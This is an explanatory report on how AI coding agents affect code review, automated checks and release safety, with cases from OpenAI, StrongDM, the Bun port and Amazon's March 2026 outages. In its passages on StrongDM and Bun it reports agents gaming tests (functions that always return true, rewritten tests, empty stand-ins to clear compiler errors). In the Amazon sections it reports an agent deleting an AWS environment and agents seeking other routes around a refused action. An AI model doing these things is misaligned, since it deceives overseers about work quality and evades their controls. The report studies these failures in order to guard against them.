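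But the revert rate is a coarse measure of harm. Engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is easier than repairing it. The rate therefore misses undiscovered security holes and faults that an agent patches in ten minutes. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without data from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also identified fixes largely from pull request titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

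Rare disasters are even harder to see in the revert rate. Suppose that skipping review lets through one database-wrecking fault per 5,000 changes. Reverting every one of those changes would raise the rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Nobody would notice that on a chart, though a single such fault might do more damage than all the saved reviewing time was worth.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and their data support that much, since a large rise in obvious faults would probably have shown up. The flat rate is very weak evidence about rare faults in payments code, or about whether anyone will understand the code in two years. The company could learn more by having engineers read a random sample of the changes it merged unread. If they read 300 and found no serious fault, the true rate would probably be below 1%, assuming they would recognise one.

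### Agent-written changes merged without review

In public GitHub data, human review recovered over much of the period in which it declined at that company. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. The difference might arise because open-source maintainers often receive changes from strangers and are free to refuse them, whereas engineers at a company may have a target to meet and usually know who sent the change. Neither study tests this explanation.

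The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes receive more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Counting her as the author makes more sense for a critical system, because a developer who asked for the wrong thing is unlikely to notice when the agent delivers it.

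Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests received no human or automated review. This figure includes pull requests that nobody merged. In repositories where the researchers could compare agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agent-written ones went unreviewed, against 35% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

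However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written pull requests. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are evaluating code, because some of those comments just direct an agent.

Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines, developers merged 12% of the agent-written pull requests that no third party had approved, compared with 61% of the human-written ones. The human rate was higher mostly because authors merged their own work. Nearly all the agent-written pull requests came from Devin, so the results may differ for other agents.

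Reviewers can also become less thorough as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, mostly during 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

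Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got into the habit of approving agents' work as their workload grew. But better agents would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers often comment because something is wrong. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

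Agarwal and colleagues see this result as the opposite of their own. Both results could be true if humans now review more changes but review each one less thoroughly.

### Who pays for the reading

Jain's argument that AI output shifts work onto reviewers fits what reviewers report. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. One respondent called it unfair if a change "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Such a change also loses the company time overall. The company would gain time if the author saved an hour and the reviewer spent ten extra minutes, but only as long as reviewers had those ten minutes.

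Rahman and colleagues call the work left to the reviewer "reviewability debt". A pull request looks finished, but the reviewer still has to find out what it is for, whether anyone tested it and who will maintain it, even if it passes the automated tests. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. For small clean-ups, 86% were likely to accept a human-written change and 74% an AI-generated one. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), at 52% and 20%. It was small for security-sensitive code, at 8% and 5%, because nearly all respondents wanted more explanation whether a human or an AI wrote the change.

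These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation. The survey also relies on reviewers' own accounts of what they do, and people who submit AI-authored changes might describe the arrangement differently.

In the 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, many practitioners think that a heavier review load makes people skim. In their view, fewer people then understand the code, which makes the next review harder and encourages more skimming. If they are right, a company that reads less code to save time may find it hard to go back, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost the skills they needed to take over.

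Agarwal and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test. They used a language model to label the documents, and people who post about AI and code review tend to have strong views. A company could test the hypothesis by asking engineers to explain a part of the system whose recent changes no one had read, then comparing their answers with those for a similar part that people had reviewed closely.

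### Deciding what people should read

A company that cannot review everything closely can make its reviewers' time go further by limiting the size of each change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents said they would put off reviewing a very large AI-authored pull request that its author had not broken down. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which projects merged larger agent-written changes less often, and one of them found this for every agent it examined. These merge rates don't show that reviewers find faults more reliably in smaller changes, because large changes often tackle harder problems and a project can reject a change without finding its faults. Agarwal and colleagues cite better evidence, from research that predates coding agents, that the size, spread and presentation of a change affect how well reviewers detect defects.

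Splitting a change helps most when each part makes sense by itself. The shop's agent could rename the discount functions in one pull request and correct the rounding rule in another, so that the reviewer sees the three lines that affect prices without hundreds of lines of renaming around them. Splitting every change at 200 lines could hide how the parts work together.

Ranking changes by risk can protect critical code without extra reviewing. Suppose 20 of the shop's 209 changes touch payments, logins or customer records. If reviewers skip 32% of changes at random, about six of those 20 go unread. If they review the risky changes first, they read all 20, but they may read fewer changes in total if the risky ones take longer.

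The hard part is ranking changes by risk, because a three-line rounding fix can look trivial but could charge every customer the wrong price. The shop should rank changes by what they can affect, not by their length or the agent's own description. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the changes ranked as low-risk, or they will not find out when the ranking is wrong.

Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample argue that requiring human sign-off only for important changes avoids delaying the rest. Of the 171 usable proposals for team rules that Rahman and colleagues collected, 15% involved sending risky changes to a suitable specialist or owner. Neither study measured whether prioritising changes in this way prevents faults. The case for it is mainly that reviewing fewer changes takes less time, which is persuasive as long as people can tell which changes are risky.

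Asking authors to explain their changes gives some of the work back to the person who saved time by using an agent. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 57% wanted a clear description before they started reviewing an AI-authored change. A vague or generic AI-generated description was the most common reason for putting off a review, at 65%.

An agent can write a fluent description of a change in seconds, though, so a good description no longer proves that anyone understands the change. When respondents judged newcomers' AI-authored work, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and 81% to evidence of testing. Only 23% gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile. The shop's reviewer could ask the developer what the new rounding rule does when a customer returns half an order. If the developer has to ask the agent, he doesn't understand the change well enough to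 take responsibility for it.

A third of the proposed rules call for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database change. This is more useful than a general request for tests because it makes the author think about how that change could fail. Some evidence suggests that formal rules alter behaviour. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes research linking projects' AI policies to more disclosure of AI use and more extensive discussion in reviews. It is less clear that explanations help people find faults. They did not help programmers judge assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment.

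Even a well-explained change needs a reviewer with time to read it. He et al. recommend planning review capacity as carefully as the capacity to write code, with targets for how many changes people review and how deeply. A target for the number alone would be easy to meet by approving changes without comment. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go without human review.

About 18% of the proposed rules would limit how much code reaches reviewers, for example by capping how many AI-authored pull requests one contributor can have open. A cap makes the shortage of review time visible to managers. If the shop can carefully review 50 changes a week and caps its agents at that number, a manager who wants 84 has to find another 17 hours of review time or openly decide which changes can go unread. Without a cap, reviewers make that decision for her by skimming. This argument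 is based on incentives, as the survey did not test whether caps work.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too many agent-written changes, and having someone else check the work of any reviewer who has approved many in a row. They have not tested either idea. Rotation would also take some changes away from the people who know the code best. If only two engineers at the shop understand payments, it should keep them on payment changes and rotate the other reviewers.

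## Letting automated checks stand in for human review

Some teams have dealt with the shortage of review time by no longer requiring a person to read the code. Tests and AI reviewers check each change, and an agent merges it once the tests pass and the reviewers report no more problems. How safe this is depends largely on where the tests came from and how often all the checks miss the same fault.

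### The case for not reading the code

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed 61% of the silent defects. At the company with the pull request target, people were approving about half of all changes without comment even before the target was introduced. Automated checks can run on every change at any hour, and a company can buy more of them as needed. Advocates add that an agent can repair a fault in minutes, so a missed fault matters less.

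Automated checks have taken work from reviewers before. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how projects came to require passing tests before a person looked at a change. People still made the final decision, but some teams have now removed that step.

One of these teams, at OpenAI, built an internal product without writing any code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, used the company's coding agent, Codex, to merge about 1,500 pull requests in five months. They produced about a million lines of code in what the team estimates was a tenth of the usual time. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until all the reviewing agents approve it. Few checks can block a merge because, as Lopopolo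 puts it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He accepts that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced code more slowly.

A team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, forbids human review. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team therefore turned to "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model helps judge what share of the runs would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

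Both accounts show that a small team can build working software this way. Neither gives the number of faults that reached users, and OpenAI sells the agent it describes. The product its team built was an internal beta, used by hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on how the team set up that repository, and that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase will hold up over years. His team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until it gave that job to agents too.

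A fault is easy to correct only if someone notices it and a new version can undo the harm. If the online shop's rounding fix overcharges 10,000 customers, correcting the code may take minutes, but refunding the customers will take much longer.

It can also be hard to find anyone responsible for a failure. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the copied service it ran against. *Harness Engineering*, a response to OpenAI on the developer Martin Fowler's website, argues for directing human input to where it matters most, without necessarily eliminating it.

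### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at a time, and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

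The port added about a million lines of code. For each piece, one agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the diff, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer spotted code that compiled without errors and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

Bun's developers had written its existing tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript that Bun can run, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Willison (2026) calls these tests a crucial enabling factor for the port. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the port when none were left. He says that the agents did not skip or delete any tests,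 and that he personally checked that the tests were running.

These tests were useful partly because they existed before the port began, so they did not reflect any misunderstanding the agents had of the task. The port also had a clear standard of correctness, since the new version was supposed to behave like the old one. The shop's rounding fix has no such standard, because the old behaviour is the fault. If an agent misreads the discount rule and writes both the code and its test from that misreading, the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

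Even with these tests, the port introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that used to work. In one case, an agent put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the step ran during debugging but not in the version that users run. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but apparently none of the tests did.

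Sumner also checked a lot of the work himself. He read much of the new code side by side with the old and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When they removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, he changed their instructions. He merged the port before he was confident enough to release it, which left time for 11 rounds of automated security review. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, which Willison confirmed by finding Rust file names in the installed program.

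The port is good evidence that strong existing tests can replace much of the line-by-line review of translated code, at least when someone who knows the code supervises. It is much weaker evidence about new features, which have no old version to compare against.

### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Most changes can't be checked against 1.4 million existing comparisons, so a company that drops human review will often depend on AI reviewers. Older AI reviewers were poor substitutes for human ones. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 240 pull requests and found that ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues the humans had raised.

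Newer models do much better on a benchmark published in October 2026. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built it from real bugs in the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs, and the code's authors had fixed them before merging. The other half had got past review, so the researchers traced the lines changed by each later fix back to the pull request that had introduced the bug.

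Language models filtered out complaints that did not describe real bugs, and the researchers judged 37 of a sample of 40 to be valid. This produced 1,000 pull requests, each with a known bug. Another 800 came from two large private repositories at one company.

Each AI reviewer received the repository as it stood at the time, along with the change and its description, but was not told that there was a bug to find. The best model, Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of the open-source cases. Its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so in 47.7% of cases. On the private repositories, detection was up to 25.5% lower.

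Yang and colleagues could not measure a false alarm rate on clean changes, because every pull request in the benchmark contains a known bug. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and those other than the known bug could have been unrecorded real bugs, trivial points or mistakes.

If the shop ran Opus 5 on 84 changes a week, it would get about 500 findings. Reading incorrect findings wastes people's time, and an agent that acts on them automatically may introduce new faults through needless edits. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones. Pull requests also took longer to close.

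AI reviewers were less likely to find the bug in a large change, or in one that mixed several kinds of file. They did better on severe bugs than on minor ones, and much better on bugs visible in the changed lines than on those that required knowledge of the rest of the system. Only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source ones, which explains some of the drop in detection. AI reviewers also did worse on pull requests that fix bugs, like the shop's rounding fix. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may focus on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks.

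The AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most of their misses came after they had opened the right file. They mostly read the code, running it in only about 8% of their steps.

AI reviewers sometimes accepted the author's claims about the code. In a pull request from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the code didn't do what a code comment and the description said it was supposed to do, but every model approved it. An agent that confidently describes its own faulty change could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

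### Giving a person the AI's review

A company might instead keep its human reviewer and give her the AI's review as a starting point. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. Each developer did up to three reviews, each under a different condition: without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this last review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

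Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. They mostly commented on the places it had flagged, while developers working without help commented on much more varied parts of the code. Those with GPT-4's review reported more minor issues than the unaided developers, but not a greater number of serious ones. They also took about as long and were no more confident in the result. Even a review that listed every planted problem saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

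GPT-4 is much weaker than the best models in the October benchmark, so a current AI reviewer would probably help people find more serious bugs, but the effect on attention could remain. Suppose an AI reviewer flags three places in the shop's payment code and misses a fault in a fourth. A developer who looks only at the flagged places will not find the fault, even though she is there mainly to catch what the AI misses.

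### Correlated error

A second check reduces the number of missed faults only if it catches some that the first one misses. The share that gets past both an AI reviewer and a person is

missed by both = share the AI misses × share of those that the person also misses.

Suppose a person misses 60% of faulty changes and an AI reviewer misses 30%. Out of 100 faulty changes, 30 get past the AI. How many of those also get past the person depends on how much her errors overlap with the AI's.

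| How the person's errors relate to the AI's | Share of the AI's misses that she also misses | Missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 18 |
| The AI's approval makes her less careful | 80% | 24 |
| She catches nothing that the AI misses | 100% | 30 |

The reviewer's errors are correlated with the AI's if she is more likely to miss a fault when the AI has missed it, and independent if she is not. If the AI has already caught all 40 of the 100 faults that she catches, the company could remove her from the process without missing any more faults.

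Advocates of automated review are partly right, because a human reviewer who merely follows the AI adds little. But a company can also respond by making the human review more independent. If the AI's approval makes reviewers less careful, they could review the change before seeing the AI's verdict. That will not help with faults that are hard for both the reviewer and the AI to detect.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that human reviewers and Opus 5 miss many of the same bugs. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that the reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. If the errors were independent, these rates would be about equal, and about 14% of the bugs would have got past both, rather than the actual 17.9%. The researchers took half of the bugs from each group, so 17.9% is not an estimate of what a real team would miss. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found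 yet, which are probably the hardest for both to catch.

Adding another AI reviewer costs less than adding a person, but it may not be very independent of the first. Yang and colleagues had one agent combine three AI reviews of the same change. This raised detection by two to five percentage points at more than three times the cost, and three different models did no better than the same model used three times. A test that runs the code may be more likely to catch something new, unless the agent wrote both the test and the code from the same misreading.

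### When one tool relies on another

Automated checks can also rely too much on one another. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and report possible faults, and some toolchains pass these reports to a language model for a verdict. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when the reports are wrong. They took vulnerable and repaired versions of functions from real projects and asked models whether each version was safe. Each model judged the same functions with true notes from an analysis tool and again with notes the researchers had falsified. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that the repaired version still lacked one.

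The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same parts of the code. Four of the seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the study's 11 model configurations, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

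The models' written answers suggest a reason. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It usually looked for and found a check that a note described as missing, but when a note described a check as present, it more often just repeated the claim. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, in which people don't check easily available evidence.

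Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised detection by 18 points in an early trial, but most of that gain disappeared on new functions. It worked better to verify the claims in a separate step, where one call to the model checked each claim against the code and a second call judged the function, given the claims that the code contradicted. On new data, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

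The models in this study received isolated functions, and most ran without extended reasoning. An agent that can explore a whole repository might do better. But an AI reviewer in a toolchain often receives similar assurances, such as a message that the tests passed or that a scanner found nothing. Sumner's reviewers avoided some of this risk because they saw only the diff.

### What can merge without a person

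Yang and colleagues conclude that their results support merging without human review only for narrow, low-consequence pull requests. At the shop, these might include fixes to help pages and small changes to an internal sales report. The Bun port suggests that larger mechanical changes, such as renaming functions throughout the code, may need much less human reading if thorough tests already exist and the agent cannot edit them.

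A person should still review the rounding fix because it affects payments, no existing test defines the right answer, and AI reviewers are worse at checking bug fixes. Changes to logins, permissions and customer records also need human review. So do changes to the tests or the AI reviewer's instructions, since an agent that can weaken the checks could then merge a faulty change.

The shop should also estimate how many faults it will let through. Suppose it merges 34 low-risk changes a week after AI review alone, 5% of them contain a fault, and the AI misses 30% of those. About one fault will get through every two weeks. The shop could probably accept this if the usual result is a misaligned column in a sales report.

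The shop needs its own miss rate for this calculation, because AI reviewers did much worse on private code than on open-source projects. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a benchmark from their own repositories. The shop could collect 50 old pull requests that turned out to contain bugs, run the AI reviewer on each as it stood before merging, and count how many bugs it misses. If it misses 15, or 30%, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 44%, so the shop should plan for a rate well above 30%. To get a rough false alarm rate, the shop could also run the reviewer on some changes that seem sound and have an engineer judge its findings.

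The shop would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed some that the older ones had caught.

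## Releasing changes to live systems

The harm from a faulty change depends on how many customers it reaches and how long it stays in production, so a team can still limit the harm from mistakes that its reviewers and tests missed. Amazon's retail site had two large outages in one week of March 2026. Most of the public argument about them concerned AI, but how the mistakes reached so many customers matters at least as much.

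### Between approval and full effect

Suppose a reviewer has approved the online shop's rounding fix. The shop can still limit the damage if the fix is wrong.

Two-person authorisation means nobody can put a change live alone. The second person judges the release rather than the code. She considers whether the change is going to the right system, whether the timing is sensible and how the team would undo it. For example, she might hold back a rounding fix because the biggest sale of the year starts in an hour.

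Validation is an automated check of exactly what is about to go live. A simple check rejects impossible values, such as a discount of 150%. A better one uses what the team knows about the change. For example, the rounding fix should alter an item's price by at most a penny, so the shop can run yesterday's orders through the old and new versions and block the release if any item's price differs by more than a penny.

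In a staged release, often called a canary release, a small share of customers get the new version first. Monitoring software compares them with customers still on the old version and halts the release if the new version does markedly worse. Comparing two groups at the same moment works better than comparing today with yesterday, because a sale or a problem at the payment provider affects both groups.

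Rollback returns everyone to the previous version. It is quickest when the old version is still running, because the shop only has to redirect customers to it.

| Safeguard | What it catches or limits | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorisation | Wrong target, bad timing, changes that only one person knows about | Faults that only a close reading of the code would reveal |
| Validation | Impossible values, unexpected differences in results | Plausible wrong values, such as a 50% discount instead of 5% |
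| Staged release | Harm from faults that appear with real customers | Faults that appear only under full load, or weeks later |
| Automatic halting | Sudden rises in errors or falls in orders, even at night | Faults that leave every monitored figure looking normal |
| Rollback | The length of an outage | Damage that the new version has already done to data |

### How many customers, and for how long

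The cost of a fault that stops people from ordering is roughly

lost orders = orders per minute × share of customers on the new version × share of their orders that fail × minutes until the release stops.

Suppose the shop takes seven orders a minute, or about 10,000 a day, and a new version breaks every checkout. If the shop releases it to everyone and takes an hour to react, it loses 420 orders. If it releases the version to 10% of customers and halts after ten minutes, it loses about seven, which is enough to notice the problem because every checkout fails. Starting with 1% would be a mistake, because the shop would expect fewer than one order from that group in ten minutes and might widen the release without having learned anything. A company as large as Amazon can learn a lot from 1% of its customers, but a small shop needs a larger share or more time.

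Milder faults take much longer to find. If the new version breaks one checkout in 100, the shop needs about 300 checkouts on that version for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reaching that number takes about seven hours if 10% of customers get the new version, and about three days if 1% do. A single failure may not stand out, because some checkouts fail anyway when a bank declines a card.

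A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. If it checks every minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in 1,000 checks, a sound release that stays at 10% for seven hours has about a one-in-three chance of being halted unnecessarily. Engineers who often see this will start overriding the monitor.

What the shop monitors matters too. Customers overcharged by a penny still complete their orders, so neither the error rate nor the number of sales would reveal a faulty rounding fix. The shop would have to compare the prices themselves.

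An agent that runs a release should not be able to change the halting threshold or resume a halted release. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that an agent refused an action without explanation tries to reach the same goal by other means. He found that agents did much better when they were also told why the action was refused. Explaining refusals is worthwhile, but giving the agent a credential that cannot override the halt is more dependable.

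### Why configuration changes escape

Configuration is the set of values that a program reads while it runs, such as discount rates, the database address and the switches that turn features on or off. Engineers keep it apart from the code so that they can change it without a new release, but this often lets changes bypass the safeguards too. If a marketing manager at the shop changes a discount on an internal web page, nobody opens a pull request, so no colleague reads the change and no tests run. Tests might not have helped much anyway, because they usually run with test settings, and the program first reads the live value in production.

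Many systems also send a new setting to every server within seconds. In an emergency, this lets an engineer turn off a failing feature for everyone at once. But a wrong value reaches every server just as fast, without being tried on a small group of customers first.

A bad setting can also be hard to trace. An engineer who sees orders falling will probably look at recent software releases, but rolling back the latest one won't fix the problem if the faulty setting is stored elsewhere.

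This gap matters more with agents because they can change a setting with one command. A team may require human approval for every code change but never have considered settings. It can fix this by treating settings like code, which means keeping them in the repository, where changes are recorded and reviewed, then validating them, releasing them in stages and practising rollbacks.

Staging every change to settings would slow down the emergency switch. To avoid this, the shop can keep a fast route for a short list of switches that its engineers have tested, and stage changes to all other settings.

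### Two outages at Amazon

On 2 March 2026, customers on Amazon's retail site saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. The disruption caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide, according to NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents. Amazon's internal review identified its AI coding assistant, Q, as one of the primary contributors, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*.

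The second outage, on Thursday 5 March, was far larger. It lasted from about 2 p.m. to about 8 p.m. Eastern time, according to Hollywood Life's *Amazon Outages March 2026* (2026). Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account information. Orders in the United States fell by 99%, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, according to internal figures reported by The Indian Express. Amazon told Reuters that the problem was related to "a software code deployment". The internal documents, as reported by NDTV, attribute it to a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. The Indian Express calls this one of the key factors, so there were presumably others.

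Some accounts run the two events together. The Indian Express gives a length of nearly six hours to the outage of 2 March, but the times in Hollywood Life fit 5 March, and so does the "six-hour meltdown last Thursday" that Roytburg (2026) describes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The mix-up matters because the reported link to Q concerns 2 March, and the outage of 5 March lost more than 50 times as many orders. (Lost orders are not all lost sales, since some people who could not buy a kettle in the afternoon will have bought it that evening.)

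The figures for 5 March also show how much a staged release can limit losses. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in six hours, or about 17,500 a minute. If the same change had gone to 1% of customers and an automatic halt had stopped it after ten minutes, Amazon would have lost about 1,750 orders. This assumes that the fault would have stayed within that 1%. It would have spread further if, for example, the change had broken a database that all customers share. It is not publicly known whether Amazon tried to stage the release, but orders fell by 99%, so the fault was not contained.

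### What part AI played

Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice "that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company also says that the incidents were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. It does not give the date of the AI-related incident, but the reports about Q suggest that it was the outage of 2 March.

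According to Roytburg's summary of a Financial Times report, a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the briefing also described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems or customers. Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that the Financial Times had since corrected some of its claims.

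Amazon may have deleted the reference to hide an embarrassing finding, or an editor may have removed it because the evidence didn't support it. Amazon's statement covers a few outages in one week, whereas the deleted reference covered incidents over several months. Amazon could therefore be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes had contributed to earlier incidents. Neither side has published a count of the earlier incidents that involved such changes.

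Amazon goes too far when it says that the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI". An engineer who acts on wrong advice from an automated tool has made a commission error, regardless of who typed the code. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the outdated page the tool used, but might also have noticed its date or the name of a retired system. A tool that turns the page into a confident answer can remove those clues. Amazon also says that the tool inferred its advice, so the page may never have recommended what the engineer did.

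Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends requiring agents to cite up-to-date sources. Here, a link and the date of the page's last edit would have let the engineer check easily. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, which fixes the known problem but probably leaves many other old pages for the tool to read.

Amazon's more useful admission is that its systems allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". It had similarly blamed access controls when its agent Kiro deleted an AWS environment in December. In both cases, one person's mistake could do a lot of damage before anything stopped it, and better advice from an AI tool would not have changed that.

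### The conflict over new approval rules

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. It attributed the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* repeated this as a requirement for AI-assisted changes in general, and Wharton later treated it as fact. Amazon says the claim that engineers working with AI tools face new approval requirements is false.

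Business Insider, also citing internal documents, reported a different policy, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Tier-1 systems, those that can directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to have two people review their work before making a change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. The Indian Express adds that Amazon told the owners of these systems, and their directors and vice-presidents, to audit all production code changes in their organisations.

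Treadwell described these measures as temporary and said they would introduce "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. He also promised longer-term safeguards, some deterministic and some agentic. A deterministic safeguard, such as a rule that blocks any release without a recorded approval, produces the same result every time. An agentic one relies on an AI system's judgement.

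Amazon's denial and Business Insider's report can both be accurate. The rule covers every change to 335 critical systems, including many by engineers who work with AI tools, but it does not single out those engineers. Roytburg concludes that AI-assisted changes now get more scrutiny, whatever Amazon calls it. AI-assisted changes to those 335 systems presumably did get more scrutiny, but so did handwritten ones. The sign-off rule for junior engineers remains in dispute. Amazon may have dropped the idea, or the newspaper may have misread the email.

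### What extra approval catches and what it costs

A second reviewer helps only if she checks the change herself. If each reviewer assumes the other is reading carefully, both may skim. Suppose each then misses 80% of faulty changes. Even if their errors are independent, together they miss 64%, which is worse than one careful reviewer who misses 60%. This is a realistic worry, because the students in Skitka's study did no better in pairs than alone.

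Brandwine, who does not run the retail systems, also thinks that people who approve agents' actions get steadily less careful, as Anthropic's testers seemed to. Clubic reports that he prefers automated permission rules when agents take dozens of actions a minute. Releases to critical systems are much rarer, so people may well stay more careful when approving them.

Amazon could get more from two reviewers by giving them different jobs. One could read the code while the other checks where it will be deployed, how many customers will get it first and how to roll it back. The second reviewer could then find problems that the first had not looked for.

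According to the internal documents, the change behind the outage of 5 March skipped the formal process, so requiring two approvals instead of one would not have stopped it. To stop such a change, the deployment system itself has to refuse anything that lacks a recorded approval. The least discussed parts of the reset, the compulsory approval tool and the audit of production changes, may therefore have been the most useful, provided that engineers could not bypass the tool. The public reports do not explain why someone skipped the process. An engineer might have been rushing out an urgent repair, or skipping it might have become normal in that team.

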